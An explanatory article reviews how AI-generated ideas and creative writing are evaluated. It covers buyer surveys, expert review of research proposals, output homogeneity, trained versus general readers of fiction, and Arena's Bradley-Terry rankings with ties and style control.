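Researchers usually define a creative idea as one that is both new and useful. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a participant asked to design a desk inspired by a pickle proposed a green one that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed. Raters gave it 4.78 out of 5 for originality and 1.22 for utility. Those scores average 3.0, the same as for a desk rated 3.0 on both.

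Across all 2,800 ideas, originality correlated at −0.74 with feasibility and −0.08 with utility. A panel that scored only originality would therefore tend to favour ideas that seem hard to build.

A single overall score doesn't solve this, because different panels weigh the parts differently. Liu and colleagues told raters to imagine that they were judging pitches on a television show for investors. The raters' investment scores correlated strongly with utility (0.71) and only weakly with originality (0.23). In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), academic reviewers scored research proposals, and their overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) but very little with feasibility (0.10). The same model could win with one panel and lose with the other just because they judged "good" differently.

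### A survey of possible buyers

In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would buy a product. The products came from 400 ideas for things that college students might buy for $50 or less. MBA students on a design course wrote half of the ideas in 2021, before chat models were in wide use. GPT-4 wrote the other half in 2023, 100 of them with the same instructions as the students and 100 with six successful ideas from earlier classes added to the prompt.

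College-age Americans chose one of five answers, from "definitely would not purchase" to "definitely would purchase". The researchers counted these as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and averaged the roughly 20 answers for each idea. The students' ideas scored 40.4%, GPT-4's scored 46.4%, and the ideas GPT-4 wrote after seeing examples scored 49.3%. These figures are useful for comparing ideas, but they don't mean that nearly half of the respondents would buy, because an idea that left everyone undecided would score 50%.

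GPT-4 also wrote 35 of the 40 highest-scoring ideas. To check whether its ideas scored higher just because they were better pitched, Terwiesch and colleagues had it rewrite the students' ideas in its own style. New raters scored the rewritten ideas 0.9 percentage points higher, which was not a significant difference. Style therefore explains little of GPT-4's lead of six to nine points, although these students were trained in pitching, and ideas from people without that training might have gained more.

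The rewriting test also roughly shows how much raters agree. Nobody rated both versions of an idea, and the two versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.53. Some of the mismatch may come from the new wording, but much of it probably reflects differences in what people want to buy. The survey is therefore better for comparing groups of ideas than for identifying the best single idea.

### A large panel of ordinary raters

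Half of the 2,800 ideas in the study by Liu and colleagues came from 140 people and half from seven AI models. Each idea had to improve an everyday product, either by meeting an unmet need or by borrowing from a random source such as a cactus or an orchestra. OpenAI's o3 model then rewrote every idea in one or two sentences. The researchers included four test questions in each list and excluded 108 raters who failed at least half of them.

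On average, raters found the models' ideas more original, useful and worthy of investment than people's, but less feasible. With a random source to borrow from, people averaged 2.93 out of 5 for originality, while the models ranged from 3.02 to 3.83.

Among the most original tenth of each group's ideas from random sources, people's ideas, including the pickle desk, were about as original as the models' but scored 0.81 points lower on utility. People tended to borrow a source's appearance, while models more often borrowed how it worked, as in one model's cactus backpack that collected water from the air.

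### Expert reviewers

Judging whether a research idea is new usually takes expertise, so Si and colleagues recruited specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Of the 104 participants, 49 wrote a proposal and 79 reviewed proposals, including 24 who did both. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) wrote proposals on the same topics.

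Experts might recognise an AI's style, so a language model rewrote every proposal in the same style. The first author then checked that the human proposals had lost no content. In a small test, experts could no longer tell AI proposals from human ones better than chance. But the AI's proposals averaged 1,186 words and the researchers' 902, and a rewrite that keeps all the content will keep much of that difference, so length can still be a cue.

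Each proposal received two to four reviews, and reviewers spent about half an hour on each review. On a scale of 1 to 10, human proposals averaged 4.84 for novelty and AI proposals averaged 5.64. A second set of AI proposals, which the first author picked by hand, averaged 5.81. Human proposals scored slightly higher for feasibility, but the difference was not significant.

These were probably not the researchers' best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea after joining the study. On average, they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on, so it was close to typical for them. The AI system, by contrast, selected from 4,000 short ideas it had generated for each topic.

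### How far the experts agreed

Si and colleagues measured agreement by randomly splitting each proposal's reviewers into two groups. They used one group's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the proposals, then checked whether the other group put them on the same side. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same measure gives 66.0% for reviewers at one large AI conference and 71.9% for another, where reviewers could also see experimental results. The best of five automatic judges matched the human scores 53.3% of the time.

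A single proposal's score means little, as the study's published figures show. Novelty scores from individual reviews of human proposals had a standard deviation of 1.79. With about 2.4 reviews per proposal, the averages would have a standard deviation of 1.79/√2.4, or about 1.15, even if every proposal were equally novel. Their actual standard deviation was 1.26, so most of the apparent variation between proposals could be variation between reviews.

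The comparison between humans and AI can still be sound, because it averages over 49 proposals on each side. When each proposal counts once, the AI's lead is 0.76 points, nearly three times its standard error of 0.27. Differences in reviewers' strictness don't explain the lead either. Among the 70 reviewers who scored both kinds, a reviewer's scores for the AI's proposals were on average 0.94 points higher than the same reviewer's scores for the human ones.

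| | Buyers' survey | Ordinary raters | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different ideas | 400 | 2,800 | 130 |
| Scores per idea | About 20 | About 10 | 2 to 4 |
| Agreement | Correlation of 0.53 between original and rewritten ideas | Reliability of 0.56 to 0.81 | 56.1%, with 50% expected by chance |
| More novel on average | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas |

The bottom row shows that the panels don't settle whether AI or people have more novel ideas. In the buyers' survey, a separate group of raters scored the students' ideas at 40.6% for novelty and GPT-4's at 36% to 37%. These students were taking a design course, whereas Liu and colleagues recruited online workers, and the models and instructions also differed. Any claim that AI "beats humans" at brainstorming therefore needs to specify the humans, task and measure.

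### Putting research ideas to the test

Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out proposals from the earlier study. They randomly assigned each researcher a proposal on a topic the researcher had chosen. The researchers could change experimental details but not the central method, and spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing whether a person or the AI had come up with each idea.

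The table shows average scores for the same ideas before and after the experiments.

| Measure | 19 human ideas | 24 AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores on all four, but none of those final differences is significant when each idea counts once.

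The written comments help explain the drop. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed the method would work, while reviewers of the papers could see weak results, missing comparisons and high running costs. One AI proposal called for a dataset that doesn't exist. In six others, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money. One reviewer had found such a human evaluation especially exciting at the proposal stage. Leaving out those six ideas didn't change the main result.

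Luck may have exaggerated the 1.83-point difference between the two groups' falls in effectiveness scores. Before the experiments, the 24 AI ideas scored 1.17 points higher than the 19 human ones for expected effectiveness, but the gap across all the proposals in the first study was only about 0.4. If the extra 0.75 or so came from generous reviews, it would tend to disappear in a second round, whatever the experiments showed. That could account for up to two-fifths of the difference, which would still leave more than a point.

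The human ideas' average scores hardly changed on three measures, but the scores of individual ideas changed a lot, so the stable averages are weak evidence that reviewers can judge human ideas on paper. The correlation between an idea's overall score as a proposal and as a project was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. This gives little evidence that the best-looking proposals made the best projects. With so few projects, however, a correlation would need to reach about 0.4 to be significant, so a modest link could still exist.

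A panel's score is therefore evidence of how promising an idea looks. That may be enough to choose which fundraiser ideas to discuss at a meeting, but showing that one model has better research ideas requires trying some of those ideas. Consumer products may be easier to judge from a description. Terwiesch and colleagues cite earlier research in which average purchase intent was the best indicator of a product idea's later value.

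The AI ideas in both research studies came from the same 2024 model and were only about prompting language models. The results show how far judging ideas on paper can mislead, but not whether ratings of a 2026 model's ideas would fall as much.

### When everyone gets the same idea

Suppose a parent asks a chat model for a school fundraiser idea and gets a good one, a lantern parade. The idea is worth less if every other school in town has received it too. But raters can compare it only with events they have heard of, so they would give it the same novelty score whether the model had suggested it to one parent or a thousand.

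The AI system built by Si and colleagues generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct, even though its prompt included the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction to avoid repeating them. The reviewers couldn't have noticed the repetition, because the system removed near-duplicates before choosing which ideas to develop.

To measure repetition, researchers usually turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculate the cosine similarity of each pair of embeddings, which is close to 1 for texts with very similar meanings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The average over all pairs shows how alike the ideas are.

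In the buyers' survey, the students' ideas had an average similarity of 0.22, compared with 0.41 and 0.43 for GPT-4's two sets. At least 80% of that gap remained after a model had rephrased every idea, so wording wasn't the main cause. Terwiesch and colleagues also found less variety in AI ideas in three earlier studies, though the size of the difference varied widely. These comparisons used GPT-3 and GPT-4.

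Some later models produced more varied ideas. Measured as 1 minus the average similarity, where higher means more varied, the students' ideas scored 0.773, GPT-4 Turbo's 0.756 and a mixture of ideas from four companies' models 0.763. The mixture's score was not significantly different from the students'.

How the researchers collected the ideas mattered even more. GPT-4o scored 0.679 when it wrote its ideas in batches but only 0.452 when it wrote each idea in a separate session. Within a session, the model's earlier ideas are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. A thousand parents asking separately are closer to the separate-session case. Giving GPT-4o a variety of invented personas, such as a nursing student on night shifts, raised its score to 0.757.

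### The dispute over a "hivemind"

Jiang and colleagues argue more broadly that models repeat themselves and one another across open-ended requests, and that this could make human thinking more uniform. They gave each model 100 such requests, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

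Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. A plot of 1,250 answers from 25 models showed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object mainly to the original study's baseline, which was the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1. Almost any sensible answers to the same request would be more alike than that, because they share a subject and often a format. One version of the paper by Jiang and colleagues describes the unrelated pairs as "not a matched baseline", although the version that the critics quote makes its case more strongly.

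Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter baseline: pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified these pairs both by grouping the embeddings and by having a language model label the ideas. The pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original data, 61.2% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety, which is still roughly two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

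But this remaining difference doesn't show that models repeat themselves more than people do. The stricter baseline excludes every pair of answers that express the same idea. If a thousand people wrote metaphors about time, some would choose the same one, so their answers would probably exceed this baseline too. Testing whether models are unusually repetitive requires human answers to the same requests, which Jiang and colleagues didn't collect. The critics ran a small pilot but suspected that most of the "human" answers came from AI. The students' product ideas from 2021 are valuable partly because they avoid this problem.

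The critics also reject the description of the time metaphors as two groups. They had a language model label 2,150 answers supplied by the original team, and a river appeared in 90.2% but weaving in only 3.3%. Two groups is therefore a poor description, but the answers were even more concentrated on one image than it implied. In the critics' own sample of 15 newer models, 80.5% of answers included a river. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it exaggerates how repetitive answers usually are. And people compared time to a river long before chat models existed.

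The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original one. Models often repeat ideas, and several older models gave less varied product ideas than people did. It is still unknown whether current models generally give less varied answers than people do to everyday open-ended requests.

### Scoring the idea, the best idea and the set

One set of ideas can have higher individual scores but less variety than another, so a study of brainstorming should report both measures. It should also report the best idea's score separately, because someone who brainstorms usually wants one good idea and can ignore the rest.

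Suppose five parents each ask model A for one fundraiser idea, and five others ask model B. A panel scores every idea out of 10.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and scores | Quiz night (7) four times, sponsored walk (7) | Lantern parade (9), plant sale (7), talent show (6), car wash (5), pyjama day (4) |
| Average score | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Best score | 7 | 9 |
| Different ideas | 2 | 5 |
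| Chance that two parents got the same idea | 60% | 0% |

The 60% figure for model A comes from the ten possible pairs of parents, since both parents got the quiz night in six of them. Model A would be better for a parent who wants one safe suggestion, but model B would be better for a committee that can collect all five ideas and recognise the best one. Schools competing for the same families would also prefer model B, even though model A has the higher average score.

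The best score in a long list of ideas is probably partly due to luck with the raters. If 100 ideas are equally good but the panel's averages vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the top idea will appear about one point better than it is. A second panel should rate the leading ideas again, and the models should have the same number of attempts, since more attempts give more chances of a lucky score.

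The score for the whole set also depends on who or what decides whether two ideas are the same. Embeddings can handle thousands of ideas, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that embedding similarity only modestly predicted whether two answers expressed the same idea. People can sort a smaller sample into groups, and several should sort it independently. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* found that annotators often disagreed about how similar two texts were in meaning. For example, one person may count a lantern parade and a torchlit walk as the same event, while another counts them as two.

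## Trained and general readers comparing creative writing

A story depends heavily on its wording, which people who have studied writing may judge differently from general readers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* by showing both groups the same pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by an AI model.

### The excerpts and the readers

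The trained readers were 28 writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), a US graduate degree in creative writing. The general readers were 516 college-educated people from the US and UK, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants.

The 28 writers also wrote the human excerpts. Each excerpt imitated one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Margaret Atwood, in up to 450 words. The writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what the excerpt should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which produced 150 pairs. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the author's complete works, leaving out the passage to be imitated, which produced another 90 pairs.

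Three trained readers and about 20 general readers judged each pair of excerpts on quality and style. For quality, they picked the better-written excerpt. For style, they also saw the author's original passage and picked the excerpt that captured its style better. They couldn't choose a tie, and nobody judged their own writing. The researchers didn't reveal who or what had written each excerpt, and randomised which one appeared on the left. Readers also explained each choice in two or three sentences, so the researchers could spot people whose reasons were generic or contradicted their vote. The two groups made 10,920 judgements.

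### What the odds ratios mean

Chakrabarty and colleagues report preferences as odds ratios. Odds divide the chance that something happens by the chance that it doesn't, so an excerpt that wins 75% of the time has odds of 0.75/0.25, or 3. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. In this study, it divides the AI excerpt's odds of being chosen by the human excerpt's. If the AI wins a share p of the votes, then

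OR = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

An odds ratio of 1 means no preference, and a higher one favours the AI. The ratios are squared odds, so they make preferences look stronger than they were. For example, when judging quality, trained readers chose the human excerpt about 73% of the time, or less than three times as often as the AI one, but their ratio of 0.13 could be misread as nearly eight times as often.

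The table gives each odds ratio with the AI's share of the votes. The shares for the fine-tuned models are published, and the others are calculated from the formula.

| Models and question | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Prompted, style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

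With prompting alone, trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts, while general readers modestly preferred the AI excerpts on quality and had no clear preference on style. Fine-tuning shifted both groups' preferences towards the AI excerpts, though trained readers then preferred them only slightly on quality, with a 95% confidence interval corresponding to 52% to 63% of votes.

The change may be partly because fine-tuning removed habits typical of AI writing. An automatic detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, trained readers were less likely to choose those that the detector scored as more AI-like, and clichés accounted for about a sixth of this effect. General readers didn't penalise such excerpts. The trained readers may have disliked the writing itself, or they may have marked it down because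 they recognised it as AI. Hiding the author's name can't rule out the second explanation, but asking readers to guess the author after each choice would help test it.

The human writers were imitating someone else's style and following a detailed summary, so the results don't show that readers prefer AI to these writers' own work. The study also used only 30 excerpts from fine-tuned models, each paired with three human ones. When the researchers combined both groups' votes, the AI was ahead on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, but general readers cast seven-eighths of those votes.

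The general readers' modest preference for prompted AI resembles a result from a much larger group. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a 2026 *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and 54% preferred the AI's.

### How far each group agreed

The trained readers agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. The table shows kappa for each group.

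| Models and question | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Prompted, style | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 0.54 | 0.26 |

For the quality of prompted excerpts, these kappas imply that two trained readers would make the same choice about 77% of the time and two general readers about 55%. One general reader's vote is therefore almost no help in predicting another's.

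A large enough group of general readers can still give a fairly stable result. If kappa is treated as the reliability of a single reader, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.68 for three trained readers and 0.62 for 19 general readers. Matching the three trained readers would take about 24 general readers. The two panels' results would then be about equally repeatable, but they would reflect different preferences.

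Kappa measures agreement about individual pairs, so the trained readers' kappa of 0.67 for fine-tuned models is consistent with a vote of only 58% for the AI. These readers mostly agreed on which excerpt in a pair was better, choosing the human's in some pairs and the AI's in others.

### Better readers or a shared education?

The trained readers may agree because they notice more. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared the reasons that readers gave in the same experiment, using a smaller panel of 131 general readers. The trained readers wrote an average of 126 words, against 79 for general readers, and more often pointed to particular lines. Two of them separately criticised the same excerpt for explaining too much. General readers more often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an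 imitation of David Foster Wallace. Because Wallace was known for long sentences, the complaint would be a mistake in a judgement of style, but it is a good reason for finding the writing worse.

The reasons aren't conclusive, because writing courses teach people to write this kind of criticism. The researchers also paid trained readers more, which may have made them more careful.

Alternatively, the trained readers may have learned the same taste. Nearly all came from US writing programmes, and they were aged 25 to 35. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who argues that such programmes shaped what American writers regard as good, with slogans such as "Show, don't tell" and later "Find your voice". People who have learned to dislike clichés and over-explanation will agree about excerpts that contain them, even if other readers have no reason to mind them.

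An older experiment with poems gives some support to the idea that trained and general readers value different things. Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, reanalysed ratings of 90 poems from the prestigious magazine *Poetry*, smaller magazines that paid $5 to $10 a poem, and an unedited beginners' forum. Non-experts' ratings of quality correlated at −0.33 with the prestige of the publication, so they tended to prefer the beginners' poems. Their ratings of novelty, however, correlated at +0.38 with prestige. They apparently noticed that the poems from more prestigious publications were more unusual, but still liked them less.

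A poem's place of publication reflects expert taste, so this doesn't show that the editors were right. AI judges matched the publications' ranking much better, with correlations for quality of up to 0.87, but they could have learned editors' taste or been trained on some of the poems.

Experiments could help to separate the two explanations:

| Test | If trained readers notice more | If they share a taste |
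|---|---|---|
| Hide faults in the excerpts, such as a detail that contradicts an earlier line | They find more of the faults | Both groups find about as many |
| Show general readers the lines that trained readers mentioned, then let them vote again | Many change their vote | Few do |
| Recruit experts from other countries and traditions | They agree with the MFA readers | They agree mainly with one another |
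| Test students before and after a writing degree | They get better at finding faults | Their preferences change but their fault-finding doesn't |

The second test would need a control group that sees equally plausible comments favouring the other excerpt, because some people will defer to any expert. The results could also be mixed, because a course that teaches students to notice clichés probably also teaches them to dislike clichés.

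### Twenty-five opinions on every pair

Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgements per item, which give a fuller picture of how widely opinions vary than three votes can. The 31,250 annotations cover answers to 50 open-ended requests and include 18,750 ratings of single answers and 12,500 comparisons of two answers. The 2,296 annotators came from Prolific and had English as their first language. In the comparisons, they could call either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or call the two similar.

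The researchers used entropy to measure how spread out the 25 replies were. It is 0 if everyone picks the same option and about 2.3 bits if the replies are split evenly among all five. Entropy tended to be high, and for some pairs the replies were split almost evenly among the options. But entropy can overstate disagreement about which answer is better. If 13 people call answer A much better and 12 call it slightly better, the entropy is about 1 bit, although all 25 prefer A.

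Many datasets keep only the majority's choice, which hides such differences. Suppose the parent wants a ghost story to read aloud at the fundraiser, and 25 people compare stories by models A and B. A second group of 25 compares another pair.

| Votes for A and B | A's share | Majority label | Chance that a new group of 25 would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 12 | 52% | A is better | About 42% |
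| 24 to 1 | 96% | A is better | Almost none |

Both pairs get the same label, but only the second gives the parent good reason to expect the audience to prefer A's story. The figures in the last column hold only if each share is exactly right for the wider population. A vote of 13 out of 25 is compatible with anything from about a third to 70% of people preferring A, so even 25 readers are too few to show that opinion is evenly divided.

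If A won each of ten such pairs by 13 votes to 12, a table of majority labels would give it a win rate of 100%. The effect was smaller in the experiment with human and AI excerpts. Human excerpts won about 73% of the trained readers' individual votes on quality against the prompted models, and 82.7% of pairs when Chakrabarty and Dhillon counted the majority of three readers for each pair.

Majority labels can also make a real difference harder to detect. With fine-tuned models, the majority of trained readers preferred the AI in 62.2% of pairs, and the majority of general readers did so in 68.9%. This gap was not significant with only 90 pairs. The groups differed clearly (p < 0.0001) in the analysis of 2,160 individual quality judgements, which used the larger panel of general readers.

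A 13 to 12 split can occur because readers see little difference and choose almost at random, or because about half strongly prefer one story and the rest strongly prefer the other. The five options help separate these cases, because the first would produce many replies of "similar" or "slightly better" and the second would produce many of "much better" in both directions. The MFA study used a forced choice, which can't distinguish them, so its low kappas for general readers could reflect strong personal tastes, near-indifference or careless voting.

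AI judges have particular trouble with answers that divide people. Jiang and colleagues found that AI judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.31 with people's average ratings overall, but only 0.07 for the 30 answers that divided people most, as measured by entropy. The drop depends partly on how disagreement is measured, since another of their measures gave a correlation of 0.32 for its 30 most divisive answers.

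### Scoring stories and marking phrases

A reader's preference doesn't show which qualities led to it, so some studies have readers rate qualities separately. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), 115 people scored short stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, including originality, surprise and overall creativity, without knowing who or what had written them. Half of the 200 stories came from users of a Reddit writing forum and half from five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

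Only two differences were significant, both in favour of AI. The AI stories scored 3.54 for elaboration, or richness of detail, against 3.17 for the human ones. They also scored 3.50 against 3.27 for authenticity, which the researchers defined as a genuine and personal voice. For overall creativity, the AI stories scored 3.27 and the human ones 3.16. The human stories scored higher only on surprise.

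With eleven tests at the 5% level, at least one false positive is fairly likely, and neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. Each story also received only about two ratings, and the published margins of error suggest that the study could easily miss a true difference of a third of a point.

Translation is another problem, because it could have made the two sets of stories seem more alike, especially on authenticity. About 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers, and every story was available in both Italian and English. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read them in Italian was judging a human plot in the model's wording.

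Llama 3.3, used as an AI judge, scored the AI stories higher on all 11 dimensions and gave every one the top mark for creativity. If Tutone and colleagues had used only this judge, they would have reported a clear win for AI that human readers didn't support.

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, examined much smaller pieces of text. Twenty-six professional writers made 8,618 judgements of phrases in short passages from *New Yorker* fiction and in AI passages based on summaries of that fiction. A phrase counted as creative only if they judged that it made sense by itself, fitted its context and was novel. GPT-5's description of blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" was unusual but did not fit its context.

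AI phrases were less likely than human phrases to be creative. The odds ratio for GPT-5 compared with the human writers was 0.51, so if 10% of the human phrases were creative, about 5% of GPT-5's would be. The result for Claude 4.1 was almost the same, though GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 supplied only five passages each. The older open models in the main study, which supplied 50 passages in total, had odds ratios of 0.50 to 0.59.

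Saakyan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.78 for the novelty of phrases, which is much higher than the kappas for whole excerpts but was calculated differently. The calculation sets chance agreement on a yes-or-no question at 50%, however rarely people answer yes. The writers marked only about 7% of phrases as novel, and two people who each marked 7% at random would agree on 87% of phrases and score 0.74. The figure is therefore weak evidence that writers agree about which phrases are novel.

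These studies don't necessarily contradict each other about whether AI writes well, because they used different human texts, from Reddit posts to *New Yorker* fiction, and different judges, from volunteers to professional writers.

### Designing a comparison

Evaluators should choose readers who suit the question they want to answer. To find out which model writes ghost stories that families will enjoy, they should ask families. General readers' tastes may also differ by age and background. To find out which model could help a literary magazine's editors, they should ask editors. Trained writers are probably also the best choice for finding mixed metaphors or explaining why a paragraph fails. If a study uses both general and trained readers, it should report their results separately, because a combined average mostly reflects whichever group cast more votes.

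A study should also publish the number of votes for each option on every pair. When a vote is close, the readers' written reasons may show whether they wanted different things from a story or saw little difference between the two stories.

Removing names is not enough to hide authorship. Well-read judges may recognise a published passage, so Chakrabarty and Dhillon left the famous authors' own passages out of the comparison. Both texts should also have the same formatting and similar lengths, and if they are translated, machine translation should not give them both the same style.

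A blind comparison can't show which story readers would choose if they knew a machine had written one of them. A publisher that plans to label AI fiction also needs to test this by showing the same pairs, with labels, to a second, randomly assigned group. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that readers might still buy a labelled AI book if it were much cheaper.

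## Turning public votes into model scores

Arena is a public website where anyone can compare chat models. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. Its voters are participant judges who submit their own requests.

### How a vote works

Suppose the parent planning the school fundraiser asks for ideas on Arena. Two models answer side by side, with their names hidden. One suggests a quiz night and the other a sponsored walk. The parent can vote at once or write another message. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the same two models keep answering until the parent votes, so the conversation has parallel histories. The parent can vote for the left model, the right model, a tie, or both are bad. The site then reveals the names and picks two new models for the next message. Arena's *FAQ* says that only votes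 made while the names are hidden count towards the rankings.

The only instruction to voters in Arena's *How It Works* is to decide which answer "best fits your needs". Voters receive no definition of quality, so one may reward accuracy and another a friendly tone.

In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. There was about one vote for every nine conversations, though some of the site's modes don't have voting. Voting is voluntary, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out, so the scores reflect the people who vote and the conversations they vote on, which may not be typical.

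Arena has a multi-turn category, but its FAQ and voting guide don't define it. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the similar French site compar:IA, counts a vote as multi-turn if the user had sent at least two messages before voting. This was true of 11.3% of 137,113 comparisons.

The closest figure for Arena's multi-turn share comes from about 140,000 votes that LMArena (2025) released. Around 70% were the first vote in their conversation, so in the other 30% the user had already written and voted at least once. The multi-turn share could be higher than 30%, because a first vote can also follow several messages. But the two models in a later vote are new to the conversation and may have written only one reply each.

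### The Bradley–Terry model

A plain win rate would depend on which opponents a model happened to meet. Comparing every pair equally often isn't practical either, since 129 models make 8,256 pairs. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model one score, s, and derives the chance of a win from the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores give each model a 50% chance. Under the formula, odds also multiply along a chain. If A beats B 60% of the time, its odds are 60/40, or 1.5. If B also beats C 60% of the time, then even without any votes between A and C, A's odds against C should be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a win rate of 2.25/3.25, or about 69%.

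A program searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Real votes rarely fit any set of scores perfectly. Suppose each pair of models has 100 votes, and A beats B 60 to 40, B beats C 60 to 40, but A and C tie 50 to 50. The best-fitting scores predict 53% for A against B, 53% for B against C and 57% for A against C, none of which matches the votes. Perhaps C is good at something that A is bad at, but a single score per model can't represent that.

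Only differences between scores matter, so Arena has to choose a reference point. In 2025 it set an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points. The points work like Elo ratings in chess, where a lead of 400 means ten-to-one odds of winning. A lead of about 70 points corresponds to a 60% win rate.

Arena uses each score's confidence interval to give every model a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. If there are two such models, it can rank third at best.

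### Ties and "both bad"

Ties are too common to ignore. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 and found that 35% of votes between unrelated models were ties.

Suppose A wins 50 votes, B wins 30 and 20 are ties. If the analyst drops the ties, A's win rate is 50/80, or 62.5%. Arena's usual method counts each tie as half a win for both models, which gives A 60 wins out of 100. A third method, which the statistician Davidson published in 1970, treats a tie as a separate outcome. If d is the difference between the two scores, the chances of the three outcomes are in the proportions

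A wins : tie : B wins = e^(d/2) : ν : e^(−d/2)

where ν (the Greek letter nu) measures how readily people call a tie. In the example, d is 0.51 and ν is 0.52. With the same ν, two equally good models would tie in 21% of votes. If one model were good enough to win 88% of decisive votes, ties would fall to 14%. The model therefore treats frequent ties as a sign that two models are close. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that a more flexible version of this idea fitted the votes significantly better than existing methods did.

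Researchers also disagree about "both bad" votes. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* treats them as a separate outcome, while Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* gives them the same value as a loss. If an analyst counts them as ordinary ties, two models that both write useless plans get the same result as two that both write excellent ones. That is acceptable for a ranking, because neither model beat the other, but it hides whether either plan was good.

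### Controlling for length and formatting

A model may win votes by writing longer replies, or by using more headings and bold text. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group behind the site at the time, introduced style control to separate these effects from the rest of a model's performance. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* sets out the method:

1. For both replies, count the tokens (words or parts of words), headings, bold phrases and lists.
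2. For each feature, divide the difference between the replies by their total. Replies of 520 and 500 tokens give 20/1,020, or 0.02, while replies of 40 and 20 tokens give 20/60, or 0.33. The same 20 tokens therefore matter more when replies are short.
3. Rescale the four results so that their effects are comparable.
4. Add them to the Bradley–Terry formula, each with its own coefficient.
5. Estimate the coefficients and the models' scores together from all the votes, then rank the models by score alone.

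The formula for the logarithm of A's odds becomes

ln(odds) = (s_A − s_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

where each z is a difference in style and each γ (gamma) is its coefficient. When all four differences are zero, only the scores remain, so they estimate how often voters would prefer each model if both replies had the same length and formatting. The method can separate a model from its style because the same model's replies vary. If a model wins more often when its reply is the longer one, the calculation credits that extra success to length.

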